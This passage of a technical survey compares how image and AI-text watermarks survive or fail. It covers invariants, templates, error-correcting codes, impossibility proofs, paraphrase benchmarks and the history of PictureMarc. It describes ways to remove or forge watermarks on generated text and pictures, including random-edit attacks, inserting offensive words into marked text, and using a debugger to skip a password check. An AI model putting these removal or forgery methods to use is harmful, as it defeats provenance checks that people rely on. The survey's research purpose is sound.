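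The results were weaker for Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions, whose wording is more predictable. The detector found the watermark in only about a quarter of the model's unaltered answers, which had a median length of about 100 tokens. The green-list watermark did noticeably better on the same model. *SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also reports that, in preliminary tests, the alignment-based watermark did poorly against paraphrase compared with a green list.

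The search also takes a lot of computation, which grows in proportion to the length of the key. An operator can expect to produce only about √n texts from a key of n entries before two of them start at the same place in it. The 256 entries used in the experiments are therefore enough for roughly 16 texts, and a million texts would need about a trillion entries. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, limited their tests of this scheme to 70 tokens because detection was so slow.

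### Marking what the attack leaves unchanged

O'Ruanaidh and Pereira reasoned that people can still recognise a rotated or enlarged picture, so a watermark should survive these changes too. The Fourier–Mellin transform achieves this in theory. A Fourier transform describes a picture by the strength and position of its wave patterns. Shifting the picture changes only the positions, so discarding them removes the effect of the shift. The program then redraws the strengths on a grid, with angle along one axis and the logarithm of distance from the centre along the other. Rotating the picture slides everything along the first axis. Enlarging it slides everything along the second, because multiplying a distance adds a constant to its logarithm. Applying a second Fourier transform and again discarding the positions removes the effect of these slides.

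O'Ruanaidh and Pereira concede that this was difficult to implement and of more theoretical than practical interest. Dong and colleagues found a more practical invariant. Their program converts every picture to a standard form before adding or reading the mark. It centres the picture on the average position of its brightness, shears it horizontally and vertically until certain sums over the pixels equal zero, and scales it to a standard size. They prove that a picture and all its affine distortions have the same standard form, except in unusual cases such as a perfectly symmetrical disc.

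The researchers hid 50 bits in each of ten pictures. The detector made no errors after the rotations, mirrorings and changes of proportion they tried, and at most 4.8 per cent of its bits were wrong after resizing. After StirMark's bending, 50.6 per cent were wrong, which is no better than guessing. An exact invariant therefore protected the watermark almost perfectly against the distortions it was derived for, but gave no protection against bending that looks just as harmless. It also fails when someone crops away much of the picture, though the researchers did not test cropping.

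Meaning is the natural invariant for text. Designers measure it with an encoder, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Designers can use the embedding to choose the green list or put the mark in the embedding itself.

SIR, the scheme in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), does the former. It computes an embedding of the text so far, and a second network turns this into a bias for every token in the vocabulary. A small change in meaning changes the biases only slightly, so rewording one sentence should leave the next green list almost unchanged. This protects synchronisation, but a paraphraser who replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive" still removes the evidence that "cheap" provided. The dual-embedding scheme in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language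 Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, which did comparatively well under translation, embeds the tokens as well as the context, so a synonym may keep part of the signal.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adapted the idea to models that anyone can download. Users could switch off a separate watermarking program, so *OpenStamp* builds the bias into the model's final layer. That layer chooses among a fixed set of green lists according to the meaning of the text so far. The detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original, which the developer keeps private. The table gives detectors' true positive rates, reported in August 2026, on 200-token texts that a language model had paraphrased. Rates are in per cent, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

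| Watermark | What decides the favoured tokens | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Meaning of the text so far | 90.7 | 79.1 |
| OpenStamp without its training on meaning | The model's internal state | 76.2 | 73.2 |
| SIR | Meaning of the text so far | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| Unremovable | Nothing: the bias never changes | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| Green list, imitated by a trained model | Preceding tokens | 60.2 | 59.6 |

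Training on meaning added 14.5 percentage points for one model and 5.9 for the other. OpenStamp's lead over the other schemes is harder to interpret because its detector is also more sensitive, and Bakshi and colleagues found that the same kind of detector improved the other watermarks. The imitated green list was also harder to detect than OpenStamp before any paraphrasing. SIR did slightly better than a bias that never changes, but the difference was within the variation between runs. So most of SIR's robustness could come from a list that hardly changes, while using meaning adds variety that makes the list harder to learn.

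SemStamp puts the mark in the meaning of whole sentences. Hou and colleagues use three random planes to divide the space of sentence embeddings into eight regions. The region of each sentence determines which two regions are valid for the next one. The language model writes candidate sentences until one lands in a valid region. The program also rejects candidates that land too close to a plane, since a slight change in wording could push them across it. The detector counts the sentences in valid regions and computes a z-score that compares this count with the quarter expected by chance.

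A text of ten sentences, all valid, has a z-score of about 5.5. A sentence still counts after paraphrase only if it and the sentence before it stay in their regions, just as a green token with a context width of 1 depends on the token before it. If each sentence has an 80 per cent chance of staying in its region, about 64 per cent of the evidence remains and the score falls to about 3.5.

Hou and colleagues compared SemStamp with a plain green-list watermark on 200-token news texts. They used three paraphrasers, each in an ordinary version and in one that picks the rewording that keeps the fewest of the original word pairs. The table gives the true positive rate in per cent, again at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

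| Paraphraser | Green list | SemStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 93.9 |
| Pegasus | 82.1 | 83.7 |
| Pegasus, fewest shared pairs | 42.7 | 76.7 |
| Parrot | 31.5 | 56.2 |
| Parrot, fewest shared pairs | 15.0 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4 | 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5, fewest shared pairs | 5.9 | 31.3 |

SemStamp beat the green list under every paraphraser, and its text was also closer to what the unmarked model would write. This is the best evidence here that a remedy from images can carry over to text. But SemStamp still missed two-thirds of the news texts that GPT-3.5 had reworded. The tests also suited it, because the paraphrasers rewrote one sentence at a time, which kept the sentences in order, and Hou and colleagues had trained the encoder on Pegasus's paraphrases. They acknowledge that SemStamp is not robust to a paraphraser that reorders sentences, as Dipper does. The attack on word pairs exploits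 a weakness of green lists, and Hou and colleagues tried no attack designed around SemStamp's own regions.

The model had to write an average of 13.8 sentences for each one it kept, which made generation about 21 times slower, or about five times slower without the rule against sentences near a plane.

### A fixed reference

When a pure invariant proved impractical, O'Ruanaidh and Pereira added a second hidden signal, called a template, to the picture. The template is a random pattern of points among the picture's frequencies, generated from a key, and it carries no message. The detector has the points' original positions. It finds the points in the received picture, uses their displacement to work out the angle and scale of the change, and then reads the mark in the right places. A template can be sturdier than the mark because it has to convey less information. Giving the angle and scale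 to one part in a thousand takes under 20 bits, whereas a typical mark carried about 100.

O'Ruanaidh and Pereira give no detection rates for rotated pictures. The nearest evidence is the 1999 test of their university's tool, which handled most rotations but never random bending. Another approach repeats the mark itself at known distances instead of using a separate template, so the copies serve as references for each other. Dugelay and Petitcolas give a single example, a picture from which a blind detector recovered 32 bits after StirMark's bending, mirroring and a three-degree rotation.

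In text, the closest thing to a template is a green list that never changes, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023 under the name Unigram. In both cases the detector checks for a pattern set in advance. The comparison is loose, because a template helps the detector undo a distortion, while a detector with a fixed list doesn't need to undo anything.

The fixed list guarantees detection after more word replacements than a list that depends on context. In the earlier example, a text has 120 green tokens out of 200, and the detector needs 75 to reach a z-score of 4. With a fixed list, each replacement removes at most one green token, so no choice of 45 replacements can prevent detection. With a context width of 1, each replacement can remove two, and the guarantee covers only 22 replacements. With a width of 4, it covers nine. Hou and colleagues found Unigram strongly robust to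 paraphrase, and in the OpenStamp tests the unchanging bias was also more robust than the imitated green list.

However, a fixed list is easier to learn. An attacker who knows it can hide the mark with 46 well-chosen replacements instead of about 130 random ones, and can also write a text that the detector attributes to the model. Templates have this weakness too. Dong and colleagues note that if many pictures share one template, an attacker can find it by comparing them.

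Using several secret lists makes each one harder to learn, but Pang and colleagues show that it makes the watermark easier to remove. OpenStamp also compromises by switching between lists. Hou and colleagues face a similar choice with SemStamp, since using more regions would make it harder to work out but easier for a paraphraser to disturb.

Some forgery requires no knowledge of the green list. Pang and colleagues inserted offensive words into genuinely marked texts. With Unigram, an ordinary green list and the alignment-based watermark, the median text could still pass as marked after insertions of more than 20 per cent of its length. They also had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each green-list text to make it false. About 94 per cent of the results kept a z-score above 4, and of 100 checked by hand, 92 were fluent and wrong. A mark that survives more editing lets a forger change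 more of the text without removing it. A robust mark is therefore evidence that a model wrote most of a text, but not that it wrote a particular disputed sentence.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can restore it when some symbols arrive wrong. The simplest code repeats each symbol and takes a majority vote. In one test, O'Ruanaidh and Pereira hid the words "The watermark" in a picture and applied a version of StirMark that alters contrast without moving pixels. At the stronger setting, about 4 per cent of the bits came back wrong, which garbled a few letters. A code with modest redundancy could have repaired these errors.

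Dong and colleagues measured 50.6 per cent wrong bits after bending, which no error-correcting code could have repaired. When half the bits are wrong, the received message is unrelated to the one sent, and a majority vote among repeated bits cannot recover it. Repetition can, however, prevent misalignment from doing this much damage. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, repeated each element of a sound watermark over a small region of time and pitch, and had the detector read only the centre of each region. A recording could then drift by up to about 1 per cent without moving the centre out of its region. For larger but steady changes, the detector tried 105 combinations of speed and pitch. This worked because listeners would not accept a recording distorted beyond those limits.

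For text, Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed codes with mathematical guarantees, whose output looks like coin flips to anyone without the key. A program can use such a codeword in place of the random numbers that normally determine the model's next token. No efficient test that lacks the key can then tell marked text from unmarked, but a detector with the key can recognise the codeword even after some errors. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows conversely that any watermark that is undetectable in this sense and survives a given kind of error yields a pseudorandom code that survives it too.

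Deleting a symbol from an ordinary codeword shifts all the later ones, which makes the codeword hard to decode. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, avoid this by treating each token as the number of a position in the codeword. The detector checks which positions the tokens refer to, regardless of their order, so deleting a token affects only one position. A fixed green list has a similar advantage, but here the program draws a new codeword each time, so there is no single list to learn.

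| Watermark | Changes the proof covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Replacement of a fixed share of tokens; with insertions and deletions, only a share that shrinks as the compared passages get longer | Enough freedom in word choice |
| Christ and Gunn | Cropping, and replacements and deletions at random places up to a fixed rate | For deletions, a strong assumption about how the model chooses words |
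| Golowich and Moitra | Any replacements, insertions and deletions up to a fixed share, even if an attacker picks them | Freedom in word choice throughout, a large vocabulary and a standard cryptographic assumption |

Golowich and Moitra prove that the chance of missing a mark becomes negligible as a security setting grows, with the vocabulary and the length of the text growing alongside it. The proof doesn't give a detection rate for a 200-token answer from an existing model. It also makes a demanding assumption, that the model's freedom in choosing each token averages at least a fixed share of the maximum, which is about 15.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 50,000. The model has almost no freedom after a word like "Barack", because the next word is nearly certain.

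A full paraphrase falls outside all three guarantees, because each covers only a limited number of edits and a paraphrase can exceed that limit. Someone might reword "The committee rejected the proposal because of its cost" as "Cost was why the committee turned the plan down". That takes at least eight single-word edits in a nine-word sentence, though the meaning is almost the same. Golowich and Moitra say a mark should withstand, for example, the replacement of 5 per cent of words with synonyms. They see robust watermarks as aimed at honest editors and people who cheat with little effort, such as a student with an essay due soon, because a determined attacker could use an unmarked model instead.

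### Exact and approximate invariants

Image repairs worked best where the distortion had few parameters. Six numbers describe any affine distortion of a picture, so a detector can search for them, estimate them from a template or use an invariant that cancels their effect exactly. Bending has far more parameters, and the exact invariant failed on bent pictures, but mesh registration could still estimate the bending because the picture's content was still there to match. Rewording has no comparable set of parameters to estimate. If 100 words in a text each have five acceptable alternatives, the text has about 10⁷⁰ versions, and many paraphrases also change the order and structure of the sentences.

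Meaning is also a less exact invariant than those used for images. Rotating an image leaves its Fourier–Mellin description mathematically unchanged, apart from rounding and edge effects. An encoder only tends to give paraphrases similar embeddings, and a small difference can move a sentence across a region boundary. *k-SemStamp* (2024) points out that SemStamp's random planes may separate sentences with similar meanings. It instead draws the regions around clusters of sentences on a given subject, and reports greater robustness and fewer rejected candidates. *SimMark* (2025) puts the mark in the similarity between consecutive sentences, and reports better resistance to paraphrase than earlier sentence-level schemes.

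Even a perfect encoder would face another limit. Affine distortions use up only six of the degrees of freedom in a picture, which may have 262,144 pixels, so almost everything else can still carry a mark. Paraphrase uses up most of the choices a writer makes. *PASA* (2026) includes a theorem that measures the consequence. Suppose that all possible answers fall into K classes of meaning, and that a paraphraser can turn any answer into any other in the same class. Only the choice of class can then carry the mark. If the watermark may not change the model's probabilities, the smallest achievable share of missed texts is

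Σ max(pₖ − α, 0)

where pₖ is the probability of class k and α is the false positive rate. With K equally likely classes, this equals 1 − Kα as long as K is no more than 1/α. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, even the best possible scheme misses 90 per cent of marked texts when there are ten classes, and half of them when there are 50. The limit disappears at 100 classes.

A long essay has far more possible meanings than that. Ten sentences that can each fall into any of eight regions allow about a billion combinations. But if a model gives the same answer to a factual question nine times out of ten, varying only the wording, a detector that relies on meaning alone will miss at least 89 per cent of the watermarked answers.

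## Proofs and experiments that cover both media

The theorem in *PASA* limits how well a watermark can survive paraphrasing that keeps a text's meaning. But many people who want to remove a watermark don't need to keep the meaning. A student can replace a watermarked essay with any other that would get the same grade, and someone who needs a picture of a beach can use any good one. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that, under two assumptions, no watermark in any medium can withstand an attacker who only needs an equally good replacement.

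### An impossibility theorem for any medium

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the image or text noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks but does not rule out weak ones, including those of Christ and Gunn and of Golowich and Moitra.

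In the theorem, quality is a function that gives any answer to a given request a score between 0 and 1. An attack succeeds if the detector does not flag the new answer and that answer scores at least as high as the watermarked one.

One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed answer is still as good as before. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is no harder than writing it, so the attacker could use the watermarked model itself to judge. The other assumption is that each small random change has some minimum chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of them can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through bad ones. Such a series is said to mix, just as repeated shuffling mixes a pack of cards until their order no longer depends on the order they started in.

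In the proof, the attacker keeps making random changes and discards any that lower the answer's grade. Once the series has mixed, the current answer is a random draw from the good answers, and its probabilities do not depend on the watermark's key. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags an answer chosen independently of the key at most 1 per cent of the time, so the attack should succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The basic version of the theorem guarantees only half that rate, because it assumes mixing only among answers at least as good as a typical marked one. A fuller version also assumes mixing at lower grades and guarantees close to 99 per cent.

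This argument does not depend on whether the output is text or an image. It requires a request with many good answers, but so does watermarking, since a model cannot mark the only correct answer to a sum. The theorem does not specify how many changes mixing takes, so it could be true even if the attack needed too many changes for anyone to carry it out.

The argument fails if the attacker has to keep the meaning, because the attacker can then reach only paraphrases of the marked answer. The key influenced which answer the model gave, so it also influenced which paraphrases the attacker can reach, and a mark in the choice of meaning could survive. The theorem therefore does not prove that paraphrase removes every text watermark.

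It fits the image watermarks of the 1990s no better. Someone who copied a photograph of King's College Chapel to sell it wanted that photograph, not a different one of equal quality, so StirMark had to defeat the watermark while preserving the picture.

### One attack on five watermarks

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks and two image watermarks. For the text watermarks, Llama-2-7B generated 200-token continuations of news articles. GPT-4 compared the altered items with the marked ones. Its score in the table can range from −1, if it always strongly preferred the marked item, to +1, if it always strongly preferred the altered one. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked item would give at least as strong evidence of a watermark.

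| Watermark | Evidence before | Evidence after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (text) | z = 6.24 | z = 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram, a fixed green list (text) | z = 8.21 | z = 1.46 | −0.081 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' alignment-based mark (text) | z = 3.54 | z = 0.75 | −0.068 |
| Stable Signature (image) | p = 0.000006 | p = 0.059 | −0.088 |
| Stable Diffusion's default frequency mark (image) | p = 0.00002 | p = 0.206 | −0.138 |

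A p-value of 0.000006 corresponds to a z-score of about 4.4, and one of 0.059 to about 1.6. The evidence for Stable Signature therefore ended up about as strong as the evidence for the green list, with the same average loss of quality.

An average z-score of 1.63 means that some of the watermark remains. If the scores vary as much as those of unmarked texts, a detector with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would still flag about half of the altered texts, and one with a z-score threshold of 4 would flag about 1 per cent. The experimenters chose the number of changes to bring the average score to roughly 1.63, and expected more changes to weaken the watermark further.

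The z-score of unaltered text kept rising with length, but the z-score of attacked text levelled off, so longer texts did not restore detection. The rule that four times as much text doubles the score holds only if rewording leaves the same share of the evidence in every passage, and a patient attacker can lower that share.

These results fit the claim that one explanation covers both media, but the watermarks tested were easy to remove. In *WAVES*, a single diffusion redraw defeated Stable Signature, and all three text watermarks depend on word choice, so ordinary paraphrase already weakens them. The five watermarks tested did not include StegaStamp, Tree-Ring or SemStamp. Zhang and colleagues call their image results preliminary because the model that made the changes was not much weaker than the watermarked one. For text, they showed that the model that made the changes was much weaker,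 since GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama-2's writing to that model's in all 40 comparisons.

The text quality scores also come only from items on which the attack succeeded. Success does not show that the changes had mixed, because a text can lose its marked words long before it loses all trace of the original.

### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions on text. They had Llama-3.1-70B write articles, essays and stories with three watermarks: the green list; SIR, which chooses its green tokens by meaning; and Adaptive, which marks only the places where the model has many plausible next tokens. They then applied seven kinds of edit, ranging from single words to whole documents, running each for 100 to 1,000 steps.

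Nobody can compute the mixing time directly, because there are too many possible texts. The researchers took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them step by step, and at intervals asked a language model which of the two the altered text came from. If the changes had mixed, the model would have been guessing and would have been right half the time. In 4,555 tests, Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin in all but 53. GPT-4o identified it in 49 of those, and o3-mini-high in the last four.

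Some of these tests used texts from partway through a series, but the result still leaves little doubt that the changes had not mixed. It is much weaker evidence that watermarks survive, because the language model was given both originals and only had to choose between them, whereas a blind detector has neither. A good paraphrase also replaces the words that carried the mark while keeping its origin obvious. The texts presumably remained traceable through their subject and their events or arguments, which a watermark in the meaning would use. The 4,555 successes are therefore more encouraging for that kind of watermark than for a green list.

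Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes could connect all good answers. Suppose *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story. Turning one into the other a few words at a time would produce muddled blends that a strict judge would reject, so the good answers may form separate groups that small changes can't connect. The proof would then fail, but an attacker needs only one unmarked answer in the same group as the marked text.

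To test the automatic judges, the researchers collected 795 human verdicts on texts after 1, 10 and 20 changes. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, so it is not quite the 77 per cent accuracy that the paper's abstract reports. This judge cost too much to use over hundreds of steps, so the attacks used a cheaper one with an F1 of 69.8. According to the human verdicts, about a third of the changes the cheaper judge approved had made the text worse.

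The researchers counted an attack as successful if the final score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, a threshold that implies a false positive rate of about 2.3 per cent. They then had people check up to 20 successes for each combination of watermark and kind of change. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its two right-hand columns give the highest rate for any kind of change.

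| Watermark | Average | Average after human review | Highest | Highest after human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 10.3 | 4.5 | 45.2 | 18.1 |
| Green list | 24.3 | 10.2 | 56.5 | 22.7 |
| SIR | 43.8 | 16.7 | 74.7 | 48.6 |

Over all three watermarks, the attacks' average success rate was 26.1 per cent before review and 10.5 per cent after it. These averages include word replacement, which never removed the Adaptive mark, so they overstate the watermarks' robustness, as the first StirMark benchmark's averages did. An attacker who could query the detector and stop at the lowest score would have succeeded 36.4 per cent of the time before review.

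In the small human review, ten volunteers, mostly with a scientific or technical background, checked 289 texts and judged 117 at least as good as the original. The 48.6 per cent for SIR is based on 13 texts out of 20, so the true figure could plausibly be between a third and three-fifths. Reviewers who rarely declare a tie will rate about half of equally good texts as worse, which may explain part of the drop from 26.1 to 10.5 per cent.

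The automatic judges date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than the models of late 2026. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make such attacks viable. Their figures therefore apply to attackers at the time, and the barrier they found has probably shrunk.

Text watermarks can fail more than 26.1 per cent of the time, since a single paraphrase hid most marked texts from Luan and colleagues' detector. The *Sandcastles* experiments are evidence against the way the theorem reaches its conclusion. The direct tests are better evidence of what paraphrase will do than either the theorem or the reply to it.

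### A proof that holds only for images

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, need no assumption about mixing. They assume that marking moves a picture by at most a distance Δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its pixels. The attacker regenerates the picture after adding random noise of strength σ to it or to a compact code for it. Any detector with a false positive rate of α, even one that has the key, then misses at least the share

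Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − LΔ/σ)

of marked pictures. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and L measures how much the compact code stretches or shrinks the mark. In one of their examples L is 1 and σ is 1.16Δ. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, no detector could then find more than about 7 per cent of the marks.

The same arithmetic applies to Cox's design. If a mark spreads evenly over 1,000 coefficients, Δ is 31.6 times the change to each one. Noise six times as strong as the mark makes Δ/σ about 5.3, close to the detection threshold. Noise of 1.16Δ would be about 37 times as strong as the mark and would ruin the picture, but a generative model can now repair the damage. Zhao and colleagues prove that the repaired picture is almost as likely to be close to the unmarked original as it would be if the noise had been added to the original.

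A larger mark forces the attacker to use more noise, which destroys more detail. StegaStamp changed pictures about four times as much as RivaGAN, another learned watermark, by the usual measure of pixel error. Of the four watermarks in the tests, only StegaStamp required heavy noise. Tree-Ring resisted the attack. It falls outside the proof because it alters the composition of the picture instead of making a small change to a finished one.

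Green-list text does not satisfy the proof's premise either, since it has no unmarked version from which to measure Δ. For a scheme that swaps synonyms in a finished text, Δ could be the number of replacements, but there is no way to add faint noise to every word as one can to every pixel of an image.

Researchers who study generated text usually measure distortion differently. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of marked and unmarked output, not two individual texts. By that measure, a watermark can have zero distortion and still be easy to detect, as Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme shows. In the image proof, a Δ of zero would mean there was no mark. The image proof explains why regeneration removes faint pixel marks so well, but by itself it gives no reason to expect paraphrase to remove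 text watermarks.

### Information hiding as a game

Information theorists treat a watermark as a message sent over a channel that an attacker controls. Pierre Moulin and Joseph O'Sullivan worked out how much information can get through in 2003, and Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, restate their result. The hider changes a host S, such as a picture, into a marked version X. The attacker changes X into Y. Each may cause only a limited amount of distortion. The decoder has Y and the key K. The capacity, in bits per pixel or coefficient, is

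C = max min [ I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K) ]

where the hider picks the method that maximises the expression and the attacker the one that minimises it. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. U is the codeword that represents the message. The first term is what the received item reveals about the codeword, and the second is the price of choosing a codeword that suits the host.

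The form of this expression goes back to Gel'fand and Pinsker, who in 1980 studied channels with a disturbance that the sender knows in advance and the receiver does not. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) describes the two problems as closely related. For a blind image detector, the disturbance is the picture, which is available to the program that adds the mark. Max Costa showed in 1983 that a known disturbance does not reduce the channel's capacity when the signals are Gaussian. In principle, a blind detector can therefore do as well as one that subtracts the original, although the original still helps with alignment. Cox's design lost so much without subtraction because it did not use the theory's method of adapting its pattern to the picture.

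If the attacker can only add Gaussian noise, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂) bits per coefficient, where D₁ is the power of the mark and D₂ is the power of the noise. When the noise has six times the amplitude of the mark, and so 36 times its power, the capacity is about 0.02 bits per coefficient, or 20 bits for 1,000 coefficients. More noise lowers the capacity but never brings it to zero.

StirMark defeated Cox's detector without contradicting this formula. A slight displacement causes a very large squared error, so a limit strict enough to rule out visible noise would also have ruled out StirMark, and the formula therefore didn't predict the attack. *Game-theoretic Analysis to Content-adaptive Reversible Watermarking* (2019) notes that later work dropped one restrictive assumption in the original game, that the attack treats each symbol or block separately. Dropping it doesn't help if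 the distortion measure still counts a shifted picture as ruined. The choice of measure also affects which attack is best, as *Information-theoretic resolution of perceptual WSS watermarking of non i.i.d. Gaussian signals* (2008) found with measures that weight some errors more heavily than others.

The results for text vary with the measure in much the same way.

| What the attacker must preserve | Images | Text |
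|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the marked item | A mark can survive noise of any finite strength, at a falling rate | Golowich and Moitra's codes survive edits to a fixed share of tokens |
| Appearance or meaning | A slight displacement defeats Cox's detector unless someone aligns the picture | Only the choice of meaning can carry a mark against an ideal paraphraser |
| Quality alone | No mark survives if small changes mix | No mark survives if small changes mix |

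For both image and text watermarks, proofs of robustness under the measure in the top row held for the attacks researchers had defined, but attackers care about the measures in the other two rows. This is the closest parallel between the two histories that the theory offers, and it concerns how designers choose their threat model more than how a detector fails.

Huo and Xiang add meaning to the game by grouping symbols into sets of synonyms and limiting the distortion of both symbols and meanings. They find that hiding a message in meanings is not always better. If the limits leave no extra tolerance for changes of meaning, the capacity cannot exceed that of the original game. For example, eight words that form four pairs of synonyms can carry 3 bits through the choice of word, but only 2 through the choice of meaning. The extra bit survives if the attacker leaves the words alone, but an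 attacker who can swap synonyms freely can erase it. The model assigns meanings symbol by symbol, so it does not describe a paraphrase that merges or reorders sentences.

### Limits for language models

He, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* that the classical results don't cover marking a text during generation, because they assume the content exists before it is marked. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) name two further differences in *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*: the detector does not know the model's probabilities, and the program marks one token at a time instead of planning a whole sequence.

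He and colleagues derive the smallest share of marked texts that any scheme must miss if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They use the same formula as *PASA* but apply it to individual texts instead of classes of meaning. For each text whose probability exceeds the false positive rate, the formula adds the excess to the total. One of the paper's examples has three possible texts, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a false positive rate of 1/4. Even the best scheme then misses a third of marked texts. A paraphraser can raise this share by merging texts that the detector could otherwise have told apart. If it can turn the first two texts into each other, they form one class with a probability of 5/6, and the share missed rises to 7/12, or 58 per cent.

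In long, open-ended writing, any one text is so improbable that the limit is practically zero before any rewording. The limit is high for predictable text, which is consistent with the weak scores of green lists on set phrases and code. A scheme that changes the model's probabilities, as a green list does, can get below this limit.

The limit is tighter when a watermark carries a message. In the paper on multi-bit watermarks, the detector has to divide its total false positive rate among all possible messages. With 1,000 messages and a total rate of 1 per cent, each message gets a rate of 0.001 per cent.

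*Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Guo, Kann and colleagues, 2026) applies Gel'fand and Pinsker's 1980 result to models that draft a block of tokens together. Drafting this way makes the probabilities at later positions available before the earlier tokens are settled, as the result requires. When every position is an even choice between two random tokens, the method can hide about half a bit per token. It splits the vocabulary into two halves, and a position can carry a bit when its two candidates fall in different halves, which happens about half the time. At that rate, a 24-bit identifier would need at least 48 tokens. In this setup, the decoder receives the text unedited.

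In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure, for both text and images, how much each part of an item reveals about the secret it carries. A green list spreads that information thinly over every token, whereas Tree-Ring concentrates it in a few frequency components of the starting noise. They also prove that, for schemes that leave the model's output statistically unchanged, tracing a text to one of N users takes about log N / h tokens, where h is the average freedom of choice per token. With a million users and an h of 1 in natural units, that is about 14 tokens, and a low false positive rate requires more. Their method requires the text to line up exactly with the key, and they leave the case of edited text open.

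These limits describe how much watermark a text can carry when the model outputs it. They show that natural language usually has room for a watermark, which researchers in the 1990s doubted, but not how much of the watermark survives paraphrasing.

### A benchmark of both media

Qiu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Durability*, tested four image watermarks and four text watermarks on a shared benchmark. They used eight models that generate pictures and eight that write descriptions of them. The image tests apply 20 kinds of damage at five strengths, including noise, blur, artificial snow, rotation and bending. The text tests apply 19 kinds, from typing errors and synonyms to translation and paraphrase by Dipper. The table gives the detection rate in per cent, averaged over the eight models.

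| Watermark | Medium | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | Image | 96 | 17 |
| RivaGAN | Image | 97 | 29 |
| SSL | Image | 92 | 23 |
| StegaStamp | Image | 85 | 15 |
| Green list | Text | 100 | 31 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | Text | 99 | 31 |
| Synonym replacement in finished text | Text | 100 | 25 |
| Unigram | Text | 99 | 4 |

The averages after damage are 21 per cent for images and 23 per cent for text. This similarity is little evidence that the two kinds of watermark are equally fragile, because nobody matched the strength of the damage across the media, and there is no obvious way to equate an amount of artificial snow with a number of typing errors. With milder blurring or fewer typos, either average could have been much higher.

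The rankings also conflict with other tests. StegaStamp did worst of the image watermarks here but best in *WAVES*. Unigram did far worse than the ordinary green list, although Hou and colleagues found it strongly robust to paraphrase. Qiu and colleagues report that the detector read between 2 and 7 per cent of the bits correctly in images and between 43 and 68 per cent in text. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the figures probably measure different things in the two media. In their introduction, they describe a casual rewrite as the most harmful change to text, but in their conclusions they say it is character-level errors. They also describe SSL as the most stable image watermark in the introduction and RivaGAN as the most stable in the conclusions.

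The five-watermark experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison, because GPT-4 judged both media and the evidence is on the same statistical scale. But it can't show which medium's watermarks are more robust, because the experimenters decided how long to continue the text attack by watching the average score fall.

Neither study realigned the altered items with their originals to test whether image and text watermarks fail by the same mechanism. The benchmark's bent pictures and Dipper paraphrases would be suitable for this test.

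## What deployed image and text watermarks show

In an experiment, the tester knows which items carry a watermark and can count the ones the detector misses. Operators usually can't do this on the open web, because the detector gives the same negative result for a picture that lost its watermark as for one that never had one. The record of deployed watermarks therefore doesn't provide trustworthy removal rates, but it is better evidence of which weaknesses people exploited first and how far operators trusted their own watermarks.

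### PictureMarc and the web crawlers

Digimarc sold PictureMarc by subscription. A photographer who registered and paid received a public ID and a two-digit password, and the program hid the ID in the photographer's pictures. The first attack on PictureMarc to circulate on the internet appeared in August 1997, three months before StirMark. According to Petitcolas and colleagues, it used a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a running program, to switch off the password check without altering the watermark signal. An impostor could also have tried all 100 possible passwords. Anyone who examined the program more closely could replace the ID in a picture that was already marked, or change the label that classed it as adult or general content.

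A stronger signal would not have prevented any of this and would only have made a forged ID last longer. Petitcolas and colleagues expected this kind of failure because most attacks on deployed cipher systems had exploited loopholes found by accident. StirMark could also remove PictureMarc's mark, but attackers could defeat the product without it.

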